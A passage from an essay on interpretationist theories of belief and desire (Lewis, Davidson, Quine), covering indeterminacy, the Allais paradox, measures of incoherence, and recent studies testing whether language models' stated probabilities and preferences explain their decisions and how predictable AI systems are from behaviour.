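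Lewis also accepted that some assignments tie for best, and held that the truth is indeterminate between them. In the 1970s he distrusted any method that claimed to settle objectively whether "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits or to brief stages of them, although his later appeal to natural properties favours the rabbits. His rule for ties is compatible with his assumption that two physically identical people must have the same beliefs because, as Byrne points out, an interpreter who finds a tie over a belief should say of both people that it is indeterminate whether they have it.

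### What the best assignments share

By Lewis's rule, a claim about what someone believes or wants is determinately true if it holds on every assignment that ties for best, and indeterminate if it holds on some and fails on others. Philosophers call this approach *supervaluationism*. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) considers it as a response to arguments that no fact settles whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

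Davidson's comparison with temperature shows how the test works. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two numbers state one fact. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit, and 40 is 104. Then:

- "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50.
- "The rise from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C" is safe, since the rises are 20 and 10 degrees on one scale and 36 and 18 on the other.

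Changing the unit and zero of utility also passes the test, because it preserves the agent's preferences and the comparisons between gaps in utility. But it can change the ratio between two utilities. The kindly cook's improved stew scored 10 and her plain stew 4 on one scale, and 25 and 13 on the other, so nobody should say that she values the improved stew two and a half times as much as the plain one.

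The optimistic cook has the same preferences as the original cook, but a mathematical transformation has raised her credence in a good dinner from 0.5 to 0.75 and adjusted her utilities to match.

| Claim about the cook | Original assignment | Optimistic assignment |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers a good dinner to a bad one | True | True |
| She is not certain which she will get | True | True |
| She thinks a good dinner is more likely than a bad one | False | True |
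| A good dinner would please her as much as a bad one would upset her | True | False |

Changing the temperature scale has no such effect, since a kitchen and a cellar that are equally warm in Celsius are equally warm in Fahrenheit. Writing the cook's credence as 50 per cent instead of 0.5 would be a change of scale, but moving it to 0.75 changes what she thinks is more likely. Williams notes that James Joyce thinks assignments related by this transformation describe different mental states.

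The same method can give her any credence in a good dinner strictly between 0 and 1. So if every assignment that fits her preferences ties for best, she is uncertain about dinner, but there is no fact about whether she thinks a good one is more likely than not.

Davidson could reply that we should not compare the credences on their own, because the utilities changed with them. In physics, some questions that seemed to have one answer turned out to depend on a choice of description. For example, whether a passenger asleep on a train is moving depends on whether we measure from the train or from the ground. Perhaps whether the cook expects a good dinner likewise depends on how we choose to divide her preferences into credences and utilities. This view is coherent, but if true it would be a surprising discovery about expectation, and the comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit gives no reason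 to believe it.

Temperature also offers some hope of breaking such ties. "Twice as hot" had no fixed meaning on ordinary thermometer scales, but physicists later found a lowest possible temperature, about −273 °C. Measured from there, 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than 10 °C. Similarly, the cook's surprise at a bad dinner, or the state of her brain, might show that one of the two assignments fits her better than the other.

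### Knowing one's own mind

Several critics of Quine, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, object that his arguments also apply to one's own words and beliefs. People usually know what they believe without studying their own behaviour, and it is hard to see how they could if there were often nothing definite to know.

Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig direct a version of this objection at Davidson. They argue that a rational agent knows her own attitudes directly, so an interpreter must allow that she might know which of two assignments is right even when all his evidence fits both. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, replies that this confuses two claims. Davidson holds that the interpreter's evidence determines all the facts about what she believes, but not that she must use that evidence to learn them. She can know her beliefs in her own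 way without knowing anything that his evidence leaves open, and Lepore and Ludwig assume the opposite without arguing for it.

The test of truth on every best assignment supports a further reply. Suppose that the two interpretations of the woman who calls emeralds "blue" tie for best, and that she says, "I believe that emeralds are blue." If she means green by "blue", she is saying that she believes emeralds are green, and on that interpretation she does. If she means blue, she is saying that she believes they are blue, and on that interpretation she does. She is therefore right about her own belief on both interpretations, even though it is indeterminate which belief it is.

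Many people will feel that they know more about their own minds than this view allows. A cook who notices that she feels hopeful about dinner seems to know something that is true on only one of the assignments. But if her hopefulness affects what she does, says or feels, it is evidence for that assignment, so the evidence did not support the assignments equally. The objection succeeds only against someone who refuses to count such evidence. Gross thinks psycholinguistics and neuroscience make more trouble for Davidson, because their findings bear on what people mean but are not available to an interpreter who only watches and listens.

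Lepore and Ludwig also complain that indeterminacy would force an interpreter to treat sentences of his own language as equivalent when he knows they differ in meaning, such as "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are blue." Davidson's comparison with temperature scales helps answer this. The numbers 20 and 68 also differ, but 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. Likewise, an interpreter can use different sentences to describe one state of mind, as long as he says which scheme of interpretation he is following.

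### Which belief caused the act

Davidson's claim that a belief and a desire caused the cook to add the sage seems to conflict with indeterminacy. If one belief made her reach for the jar, there should be a fact about which belief it was. His opponents could avoid this problem because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that reasons show how an act fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that this has nothing to do with causes.

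Lewis's view that beliefs and desires are inner states answers this. On Elliott's reading, Lewis thinks these states are probably patterns of connections between brain cells, and that we label them with contents much as we label temperatures with numbers. Water at sea level boils because of how hot it is, whether we call that 100 degrees or 212. In the same way, a definite state of the cook's brain can cause her to reach for the jar even if two labels fit it equally well. Since Lewis often treated the whole system of beliefs and desires as a single unit, he doesn't need a separate cause for each belief.

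This answer keeps the causes of an action definite, but not always the reasons for it. If the kindly and spiteful assignments really tied, the same brain state would move the cook's hand under both, and there would be no fact about whether she meant to improve the dinner or ruin it. Dennett would also find the answer harder to use, since he identifies beliefs through patterns in behaviour and does not think an interpreter needs to look inside the head.

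### Interpreters with beliefs of their own

An interpreter's judgements about Karl are beliefs too. If Karl has his beliefs because of how an interpreter would interpret him, the interpreter's beliefs seem to need an interpreter as well, and any indeterminacy in them would carry over to Karl's.

Lepore and Ludwig raise a related worry about evidence. Davidson's interpreter knows it is raining near the speaker because it looks that way to him, so he must know something about his own mind before he can interpret anyone else's. Gross replies that what matters is whether the evidence is enough to interpret the speaker, regardless of whether the interpreter got it by looking, knew it from birth or learned it from God.

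Byrne attacks the idea of an ideal interpreter more broadly. On Byrne's reading, Davidson and Dennett both claim that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would say so, and that we can know this by reflection alone. Byrne argues that this claim is false, and that it cannot explain what makes anyone a believer because it takes the interpreter's own beliefs for granted.

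Some of the counterexamples are exotic. A believer might give off rays that confuse anyone who tries to interpret him. Another might believe, on good evidence, that nobody is watching him, but have senses so sharp that he would change his mind as soon as an interpreter appeared. Byrne also sees no guarantee that an interpreter could learn every believer's language. People do learn languages, but we know this from experience.

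In a more ordinary example, you are walking in the woods and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You think "Lo, a rabbit", show no sign of having seen it, and forget it before you get home. An interpreter who knew everything you actually did might be undecided about whether you believed there was a rabbit, or might conclude that you didn't. But you definitely had the belief. If you had met a hunter a moment later, you might have told him about the rabbit.

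The obvious remedy is to tell the interpreter what you would have done in other circumstances, but Byrne objects that no ordinary observer or visiting anthropologist knows such things about you, and that any argument for the view would have to start from what such people can find out. The weaker claim that the interpreter is right whenever he does attribute a belief has the same problem. Someone who reaches for a cup seems to believe that it is there, but he may think it is an illusion and be pretending to be fooled. To rule this out, the interpreter would again need to know what that person would have done in other circumstances.

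The best reply drops the interpreter's judgement. Lewis used his all-knowing interpreter only as an illustration, and Byrne agrees that Lewis is not a target. On Lewis's view, an assignment is best because of how it relates to the physical facts, whether or not anyone judges it so. Those facts include what you would have told the hunter, so your belief about the rabbit need not be indeterminate. The view also avoids a regress of interpreters.

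This reply means giving up Davidson's idea that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker believes by observing her. Lewis also can't appeal to anyone's verdict to say which assignment is better, so he has to rely on his claim that the standards are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

### When there would be no beliefs

Quine held that if the physical facts do not settle some matter, there are no facts about it. Applied to belief, this principle removes only the beliefs that the physical facts leave open. He also thought that people could still translate one another well for practical purposes, so we could deny that there are facts about belief and continue to talk about beliefs.

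Someone might have no beliefs at all for either of two reasons. The first is that no assignment of beliefs and desires fits them well enough. Lewis allows that Karl might have no beliefs or desires, because the words "belief" and "desire" apply only to states that roughly play the roles everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires. If nothing in Karl came close, he would have none, whether or not any assignments tied.

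The other possible reason is that too many assignments fit and they agree on too little. Suppose that on one of a woman's best assignments she believes that it is raining and that bread is cheap, on another that it is dry and bread is expensive, and so on for everything she might believe. She has many beliefs on each assignment, so "she has beliefs" passes the test. But she believes no single proposition on all of them, so no one could truthfully cite a particular belief to explain what she does. Saying that she has beliefs would then tell us almost nothing about her, and we would have good reason to stop saying it.

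The bubble puzzle would leave less indeterminacy than this. Even if its rival assignments tied with the ordinary one, Karl would still have definite beliefs about the things he meets, and only his beliefs about remote matters would be indeterminate. Williams finds it plausible that the exact content of some beliefs is indeterminate, but calls accepting that much indeterminacy about remote matters "astonishingly radical".

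The optimistic cook could be a bigger threat to the idea that people have degrees of belief, depending on what counts as evidence about her. Temperature is still a real quantity when we change scales, because the order of temperatures and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. If the cook's preferences were the only evidence, all the assignments that fit them would be equally good, and for most of the things she cares about, there would be no fact about how likely she thinks they are. We could still say what she prefers, but we would have little reason to say that she also has degrees of belief.

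## Agents that fall short of ideal rationality

Most of the rival assignments discussed so far make the agent perfectly coherent, and too many of them fit. But real people make some choices that break the axioms of decision theory, so no ideally rational assignment of beliefs and desires fits their choices exactly. The interpreter has to accept one that nearly fits, and several may come equally close.

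### Two popular choices that conflict

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes, and reported the results in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. The table presents the participants' options as a lottery that draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in Israeli pounds.

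| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Option B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Option C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Option D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

When people had to choose between A and B, 82 per cent took B, the sure 2,400. When they had to choose between C and D, 83 per cent took C. Most people therefore chose both B and C.

Savage's axioms forbid this combination, because they require a choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which the acts' outcomes differ. A and B pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. So anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

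Suppose the cook prefers B and C. Let winning nothing have utility 0, winning 2,500 have utility 1, and winning 2,400 have utility x. Then:

- she prefers B to A only if x > 0.33 + 0.66x, so x must be more than about 0.971
- she prefers C to D only if 0.33 > 0.34x, so x must be less than about 0.971

No value of x meets both conditions. Giving her unusual credences about the tickets does not help either, since the argument from the axiom works whatever chances she assigns them.

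Savage himself made the same pair of choices when he first saw Allais's version. He then wrote out the tickets this way and decided that his second choice had been a mistake. An interpreter could treat the cook similarly by setting x at 0.98, which makes B correct and C a mistake, but she could equally set x at 0.96, which makes B the mistake instead.

On a third interpretation, the cook makes no mistake. Perhaps she would feel much worse about winning nothing if she had turned down a sure 2,400. If that outcome has utility −1 and x is 0.96, option A is worth 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.9536, which is less than the 0.96 that B is worth. She still prefers C to D, so both choices maximise expected utility. This interpretation splits "winning nothing" into two outcomes. An interpreter who could always split outcomes like this would never find anyone breaking the axioms, so she needs some limit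 on which differences a person can reasonably care about. People can plausibly care about regret, so this limit may not exclude the third interpretation.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the choices differently, proposing that people do not weight outcomes by their probabilities and that a certain prize attracts them more than expected utility theory predicts. On their account, neither of the cook's choices is a slip, but she isn't maximising expected utility.

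### How close is close enough?

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek complained in 2007 that Lewis gave no measure of closeness to rationality. If the correct assignment is the one that comes nearest to making the agent rational, an interpreter needs such a measure to identify it. Different measures give different results even for the cook's two choices.

| Measure of misfit | x = 0.98 (C is the slip) | x = 0.96 (B is the slip) | Closer assignment |
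|---|---|---|---|
| Number of slips | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Utility lost | 0.0032 | 0.0036 | x = 0.98 |
| Share of the better option's utility lost | 1.0% | 0.4% | x = 0.96 |

The measure in the last row also depends on the arbitrary choice of 0 as the utility of winning nothing. The interpreter could instead make the loss almost zero by moving x towards 0.971. But that would imply that the cook hardly cares which option she gets, which is false if she would pay a lot to keep B and to keep C.

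As Elliott reads him, Lewis required only near-enough rationality. He thought that an ideally rational agent would behave much as people do, apart from being supernaturally good at logic and mathematics. So he doesn't need to rank every assignment, but he does need to say when one is near enough and what to do when several are. Since he thought everyday psychology was imprecise, he could say it is indeterminate whether x is 0.96 or 0.98. Such indeterminacy is easy to accept when the assignments differ slightly over the value of money, but harder when they disagree about what someone wants.

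The standard representation theorems give no guidance on agents who fall short of ideal rationality. As Elliott points out in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, they concern highly idealised agents whose credences are always coherent and infinitely precise.

Economists and statisticians have measures of incoherence, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends several for testing language models. One measures how much money a bookmaker could be certain of taking from someone, which is 0 if the person's credences are coherent. Suppose the cook has credence 0.7 that sage will help and 0.7 that it will not. She will pay 0.35 for a bet that returns 0.50 if sage helps, and another 0.35 for a bet that returns 0.50 if it doesn't. She pays 0.70, gets back 0.50 and loses 0.20 whatever happens. No other set of bets with stakes totalling 1 guarantees the bookmaker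 more, so her incoherence is 0.20.

The economist Sydney Afriat introduced another measure, which applies to shopping. Suppose that on Monday a woman spends 10 on one basket when a second basket would have cost 9. On Tuesday, at new prices, she spends 10 on the second basket when the first would have cost 8. She seems to prefer the first basket on Monday and the second on Tuesday. To calculate Afriat's index, we shrink both budgets by the same proportion until this contradiction disappears. That happens when they fall below nine-tenths of the original amount, so she scores 0.9. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

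These measures show how far an agent is from coherence, but not which coherent assignment is closest to her. An interpreter can repair the cook's credences by changing them to 0.7 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5 and 0.5. The first two repairs change only one number, while the third makes smaller changes to both. The first makes her expect the sage to help, and the second to spoil the stew.

### Testing a model's stated probabilities

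Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person, and can ask each one in a new conversation so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this method to test whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate conversations, they gave the models the same descriptions and asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

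Yamin and colleagues did not require models to maximise expected utility exactly. They considered any agent that chooses probabilities for its actions so as to maximise

(expected utility of the mixture) − C(mixture)

where C is a strictly convex function, which usually leads the agent to spread its choices over several actions. This class of near-rational agents includes agents whose tastes vary at random and agents who are reluctant to depart from a default habit. Two tests then show whether any agent in the class could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and act as the model does.

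One test checks whether a model's decisions carry information about patients that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 24 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 6 are ill. The patients it diagnoses are six times as likely to be ill as the others, even though it gave them all the same probability. Random errors would not produce this pattern, because they would affect healthy and ill patients equally. So a near-rational agent who really believed that each patient had a 30 per cent chance would not act this way.

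A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added another. As the stated probability rises, the model's decisions should shift towards those that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five bands and, rather than assuming values for the decisions, searched for any set of values on which the decisions shifted in the right direction from each band to the next. For example, if a model could only diagnose or rule out, and it diagnosed 10 per cent of patients in a low band, 60 per cent in a middle one and 20 per cent in a high one, no set of values would work.

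The tests require that the agent's utility can depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the patient's description. Without this restriction, an interpreter could explain any behaviour by saying that the model wants to do whatever it does with each description, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's construction can treat a woman as valuing whatever she does.

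But some sensible preferences do depend on the description. A doctor might think it worse to miss heart disease in a young patient than in an old one. Suppose a model shared this preference, and young patients were also ill more often than its stated probabilities implied. Its decisions would then predict illness, even though the extra caution came from its preferences. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation could distinguish such an agent from one with better information. They choose to count as belief whatever part of the decision-making helps to predict illness. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but they could not have derived this way of dividing behaviour into belief and desire from the data.

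The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The heart disease and diabetes patients came from real records, and the children came from statistical models that a pediatrics expert had built. Each task used 200 cases, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of whether the stated probability was complete. To measure how much was missing, the researchers predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Including the decision reduced the average squared error by about 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the true average improvement could be zero. On the other test, decisions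 clearly shifted in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. Results for the remaining six were consistent with decisions that never shifted the wrong way but sometimes did not shift at all.

So no near-rational agent exactly fits any of the 16 models, but one who held the stated probabilities would often come close. These models date from 2025, so the fit may be closer for newer ones. Andrews reports other research in which models broke the axioms less often when they reasoned longer before answering.

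Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities given each level of exercise, weighted by how likely each level is. The models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act fairly consistently on its stated probabilities even if those probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

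### What the models seem to want

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, treats the models' stated probabilities as their beliefs and infers their preferences from their decisions. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed illness as 4 and deferring as 0.5. If the probability of illness is 0.1, ruling it out has the lowest expected loss, at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. At 0.3, ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.2 and diagnosing it 0.7, so deferring is best. At 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected loss of 0.4. The team looked for the losses that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness.

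Decisions calculated from the best-fitting costs and the stated probabilities matched the model's actual decisions in 61 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With the costs that the models themselves reported, the match was only 24 to 60 per cent. A high match can be weaker evidence than it looks, because some models deferred on almost every case in some tasks, and a rule of always deferring would have matched almost all of those decisions too.

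When the researchers added a model's own stated probability from an earlier conversation to the prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 100 per cent, but the costs that best explained its decisions also changed, and it now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. They also gave models accurate probabilities taken from the data. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the benefit by replacing the beliefs and keeping the old costs. But the benefits predicted this way correlated slightly negatively with the real ones (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also used costs fitted to the new decisions, though some of that rise is unsurprising because those costs came from the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting. Still, the failure of the old costs suggests that an interpreter who explains a model's behaviour under one prompt by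 its beliefs and desires cannot assume that the same desires will fit under another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the other half of the division. They had seven language models make repeated choices between two outcomes in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group, such as the followers of a religion. The researchers fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the others. By this measure, the models' preferences were very orderly, since the predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average and at least 88.9 per cent of the time for every model in every domain.

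The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model ranked this outcome highly in some cases and low in others. Three other language models, which could not see the promise, judged 8,400 pairs of results. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

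The models could do better when something else in the prompt changed:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An instruction stressing effort and the need to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no promised outcome | 40.5% |

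The judges could therefore detect better work, and the promised outcome could affect the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that orderly choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. This also matters to philosophers who, like Goldstein and Lederman, attribute desires when doing so helps explain behaviour, because the fitted utilities explain the choices very well but add nothing to an explanation of the writing.

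The models may still have these desires. A model might want more lives saved but not believe that a sponsor would pay. The result for harmful outcomes counts against this explanation a little, but training to avoid harmful requests could have lowered the quality of the work whether or not the model believed the promise. Or a model might want to do every task at its usual standard unless someone asks for more, just as a conscientious doctor treats patients she dislikes no worse than the others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how believable the promise was and give the models ways to secure the outcomes other than writing well. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work in which models' preferences did predict the donations they recommended and the requests they refused.

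Models also seem to contradict the principles they profess. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) put 23 general questions to models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed by specific cases. For example, a model might have to say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a driverless car should swerve into one person, or into two, to avoid hitting five. The paper compared how often each model favoured a principle in general with how often its choices in the specific cases matched that principle. On average, the two rates differed by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1.

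Some of these differences are not contradictions. Someone can consistently approve of killing one person to save five but not of killing two. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the specific case, the model must choose a partner while playing a character called Peter, and its answers could differ because it treats Peter as unusual. The average differences therefore overstate how inconsistent the models are.

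### What incoherence shows

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that language models will always be incoherent to some degree, because any system that produces text by predicting the next word is bound to state incoherent probabilities and make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could exploit either fault to take money from the system.

This would show that language models lack beliefs and desires only if having them required ideal rationality, in which case the people who chose B and C would lack them too. On a view like Lewis's, the amount and kind of incoherence matter, and guaranteed incoherence might still be tiny. Andrews cites research in which training reduced inconsistencies in models' forecasts, and another study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's shopping index, higher than people in similar experiments.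 But that study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to choose inconsistently. Andrews also cites studies in which many models often broke the axioms of expected utility.

The kind of incoherence matters because an interpreter can often explain a person's mistakes. Many people choose B and C because they are attracted to a sure thing, and others recognise that reason. An interpreter could explain a model's answers in a similar way if they changed only when the stakes changed. But if they changed whenever someone reordered the words of a question, attributing beliefs to the model would explain little.

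### The model or the conversation

Alternatively, the contradictory answers may come from different agents. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for every prompt because, they explain, a model often tries to stay consistent with what it has already said in a chat. This suggests that a conversation may be more coherent than the model that produces it.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to something that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than to a model or a piece of hardware. Congdon (2025) sets out the reasons in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A model is a collection of numbers that does nothing until a machine uses it. One machine serves many conversations at once, and a company can move a conversation between machines, or switch models partway through, without the user seeming to lose their conversation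 partner. Chalmers therefore identifies the partner with a *thread*, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the conversation so far. He compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which people have separate memories at work and at home, and he leans towards the view that identity follows memory rather than the body. Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as an agent.

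Chalmers avoids claiming that threads have real beliefs. He instead says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief under a suitable interpretation scheme, and he defines *quasi-desires* in the same way. An interpretationist would say that this is all there is to belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Even a simple system can meet this definition. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat's shape and a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

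The term "quasi-belief" lets people discuss what a chatbot seems to think without first settling whether it has a mind, but it doesn't help them work out what the chatbot seems to think. If two assignments fit a conversation equally well, the chatbot's quasi-beliefs are as indeterminate as beliefs would be on the interpretationist's view. If no coherent assignment fits, the "suitable scheme" has to include a measure of how close each one comes to fitting.

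Congdon objects that a user can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs with one instruction, for example by telling it to play a villain. He thinks it is then more useful to describe the model as predicting what would come next in a certain kind of text than as believing anything. Chalmers could reply that an actor who plays a villain doesn't change his beliefs either. A thread that obeys the instruction might still quasi-believe that cruelty is wrong and quasi-want to please the user with a convincing villain. To tell which description is right, an observer would need further evidence, such as whether the chatbot dropped the role when someone seemed to be in real danger.

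Treating each conversation as a separate agent removes some contradictions. Yamin and colleagues asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnostic decision in another. If two different agents answered, neither was incoherent. But dividing an agent always makes contradictions easier to remove. An interpreter could say that one agent chose B in the lottery and a different agent in the same body chose C, and that both were perfectly rational. We reject this because the woman who chose C remembers choosing B and can regret or defend it. Separate conversations usually lack this connection, so we have a better reason to divide a model into several agents than to divide a person.

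The drawback of dividing is that there is less evidence about each agent. A conversation that contains one diagnosis is consistent with a very wide range of beliefs and desires. Yamin and colleagues fitted their costs to hundreds of decisions in separate conversations, so if each conversation is an agent, those costs describe the population rather than any one agent. The interpreter also has to explain why so many separate agents behave so similarly, and the obvious explanation is that the same model produced them all.

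Lewis's idea of typical roles, which he illustrated with a mass-produced calculator, offers a way to use both the conversation and the model. Each conversation could be an agent, while an internal state's typical effects across all of the model's conversations would determine which belief or desire it is. A conversation with only one decision could then have a definite preference. But if the same state led to diagnosis in some conversations and to deferral in others with the same evidence, it would have no clear typical role, and contradictions would reappear at the level of the model.

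There must also be a limit to how finely a model is divided into agents. Congdon points out that an engineer could alternate between two models word by word and still get sensible text, and he suggests that if threads exist at all, each may last for only a single word. An agent that brief could hardly contradict itself or plan anything. Andrews advises researchers to give a model one role and test its consistency within that role, since a forecaster and an investor need not agree. He also counts it as a failure if the model changes its answer when a problem is reworded, though someone who treated each prompt as a new agent would not. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers belong to one agent before they can measure its coherence, and they can't choose the most coherent grouping, because that would always favour the smallest agents.

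## What rival assignments mean for prediction and for serving an agent's wishes

Someone who only wants to predict what the cook will do can ignore many rivals to her ordinary assignment. On one assignment she hopes for a lifeless universe and on another for a crowded one, but both imply the same actions whatever happens to her, so choosing the wrong one never leads to a wrong prediction. Other rivals agree only about what an observer has seen so far. The kindly cook and the spiteful cook both reach for the sage, but they act differently once the jar smells musty, so an observer who confuses them may soon make a wrong prediction.

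### Two treatments and one set of records

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an AI system's behaviour in one setting predicts its decisions in another. They represent its beliefs with a *world model*, which describes what causes what. In their main example, the system chooses between two treatments for patients of five equally common types, and nobody can tell a patient's type.

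| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level A | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Level B | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Level B | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Level A | Works | Works |
| 5 | Level B | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for three of the five patient types and treatment 0 for two, so a system that wants to cure people prefers treatment 1. Suppose all the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level A. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the records contain no patients of type 2, 3 or 5 at level A, so two world models can match the records exactly and still make different predictions about these patients.

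| With blood pressure fixed at level A | Treatment 0 cures | Treatment 1 cures |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | Type 4 only (0.2) | All but type 2 (0.8) |
| Second world model | All but type 1 (0.8) | Types 1 and 4 (0.4) |

Although both systems want the same thing and have behaved identically until now, the one with the first model will choose treatment 1 and the one with the second will choose treatment 0.

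The observer in this example can't predict the system's choice, even though the assumptions favor him. The system has accurate beliefs about the effects of each treatment in the familiar setting, a condition that Bellot and colleagues call *grounding*. It always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world model. The observer knows what the system wants and has unlimited records of what happens under each treatment.

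### Ruling a decision out

The records do tell the observer something. Consider the *preference gap*, which is the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 as the system sees it. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 to treatment 1 and 0.2 to treatment 0, whatever the system believes about the others. Then:

- if treatment 0 would cure all the other types and treatment 1 none, the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
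- if treatment 1 would cure all the other types and treatment 0 none, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Bellot and colleagues report these limits as −0.4 and −0.8, because they state the second for treatment 0 relative to the other treatment. Without any records, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The records narrow the range, but it still includes positive and negative numbers, so the system might choose either treatment.

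A system is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. When the system chooses between two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. When it chooses among ten, weak predictability might be enough for safety, provided the observer can rule out the dangerous one.

The paper's first theorem covers changes that fix something, such as blood pressure, at a known value. Roughly, the observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative would beat it even in the worst case, where everything the records leave open goes badly for the alternative and well for the decision. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the fixed value occurred naturally. At level A, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. If a proportion p of patients naturally have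 level A, treatment 1's success rate is at least p and treatment 0's is at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The observer can rule out treatment 0 if p is more than two-thirds, but in the example it is only 0.4. If he knows that something about blood pressure will change but has no idea what, he can never rule out any decision.

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the system's beliefs about the familiar setting be slightly inaccurate, the limits moved from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The system might also be pursuing its own idea of health instead of the official measure. If it counts at least 90 per cent of officially healthy patients as healthy, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how its idea of health relates to the official one, its behaviour is no use for prediction.

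### What a system thinks about fairness and harm

On one popular definition, a decision is fair to a woman if the outcome would have been the same had she been a man. Suppose that 70 per cent of women do well under a decision. The records cannot show how many of the same women would have done well as men, and the system's world model could put that share anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Subtracting the actual 70 per cent gives a difference of anywhere from −70 to 30 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero and spans 100 percentage points. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour that a system believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is even close to being fair.

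Harm also involves a comparison with something that did not happen. Treatment 1 harms a patient if it fails and treatment 0 would have worked. Without the second drug, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent. The system may think that treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured, and so harms nobody. Or it may think that treatment 0 would have cured exactly the 40 per cent for whom treatment 1 fails, so that treatment 1 harms all of them. The cure rates fit both opinions, but they rule out harm to more than 40 per cent of patients. The paper's summary, that nobody can infer a system's view of harm from its behaviour, is therefore a little too strong, since one of the paper's own theorems sets limits on that view.

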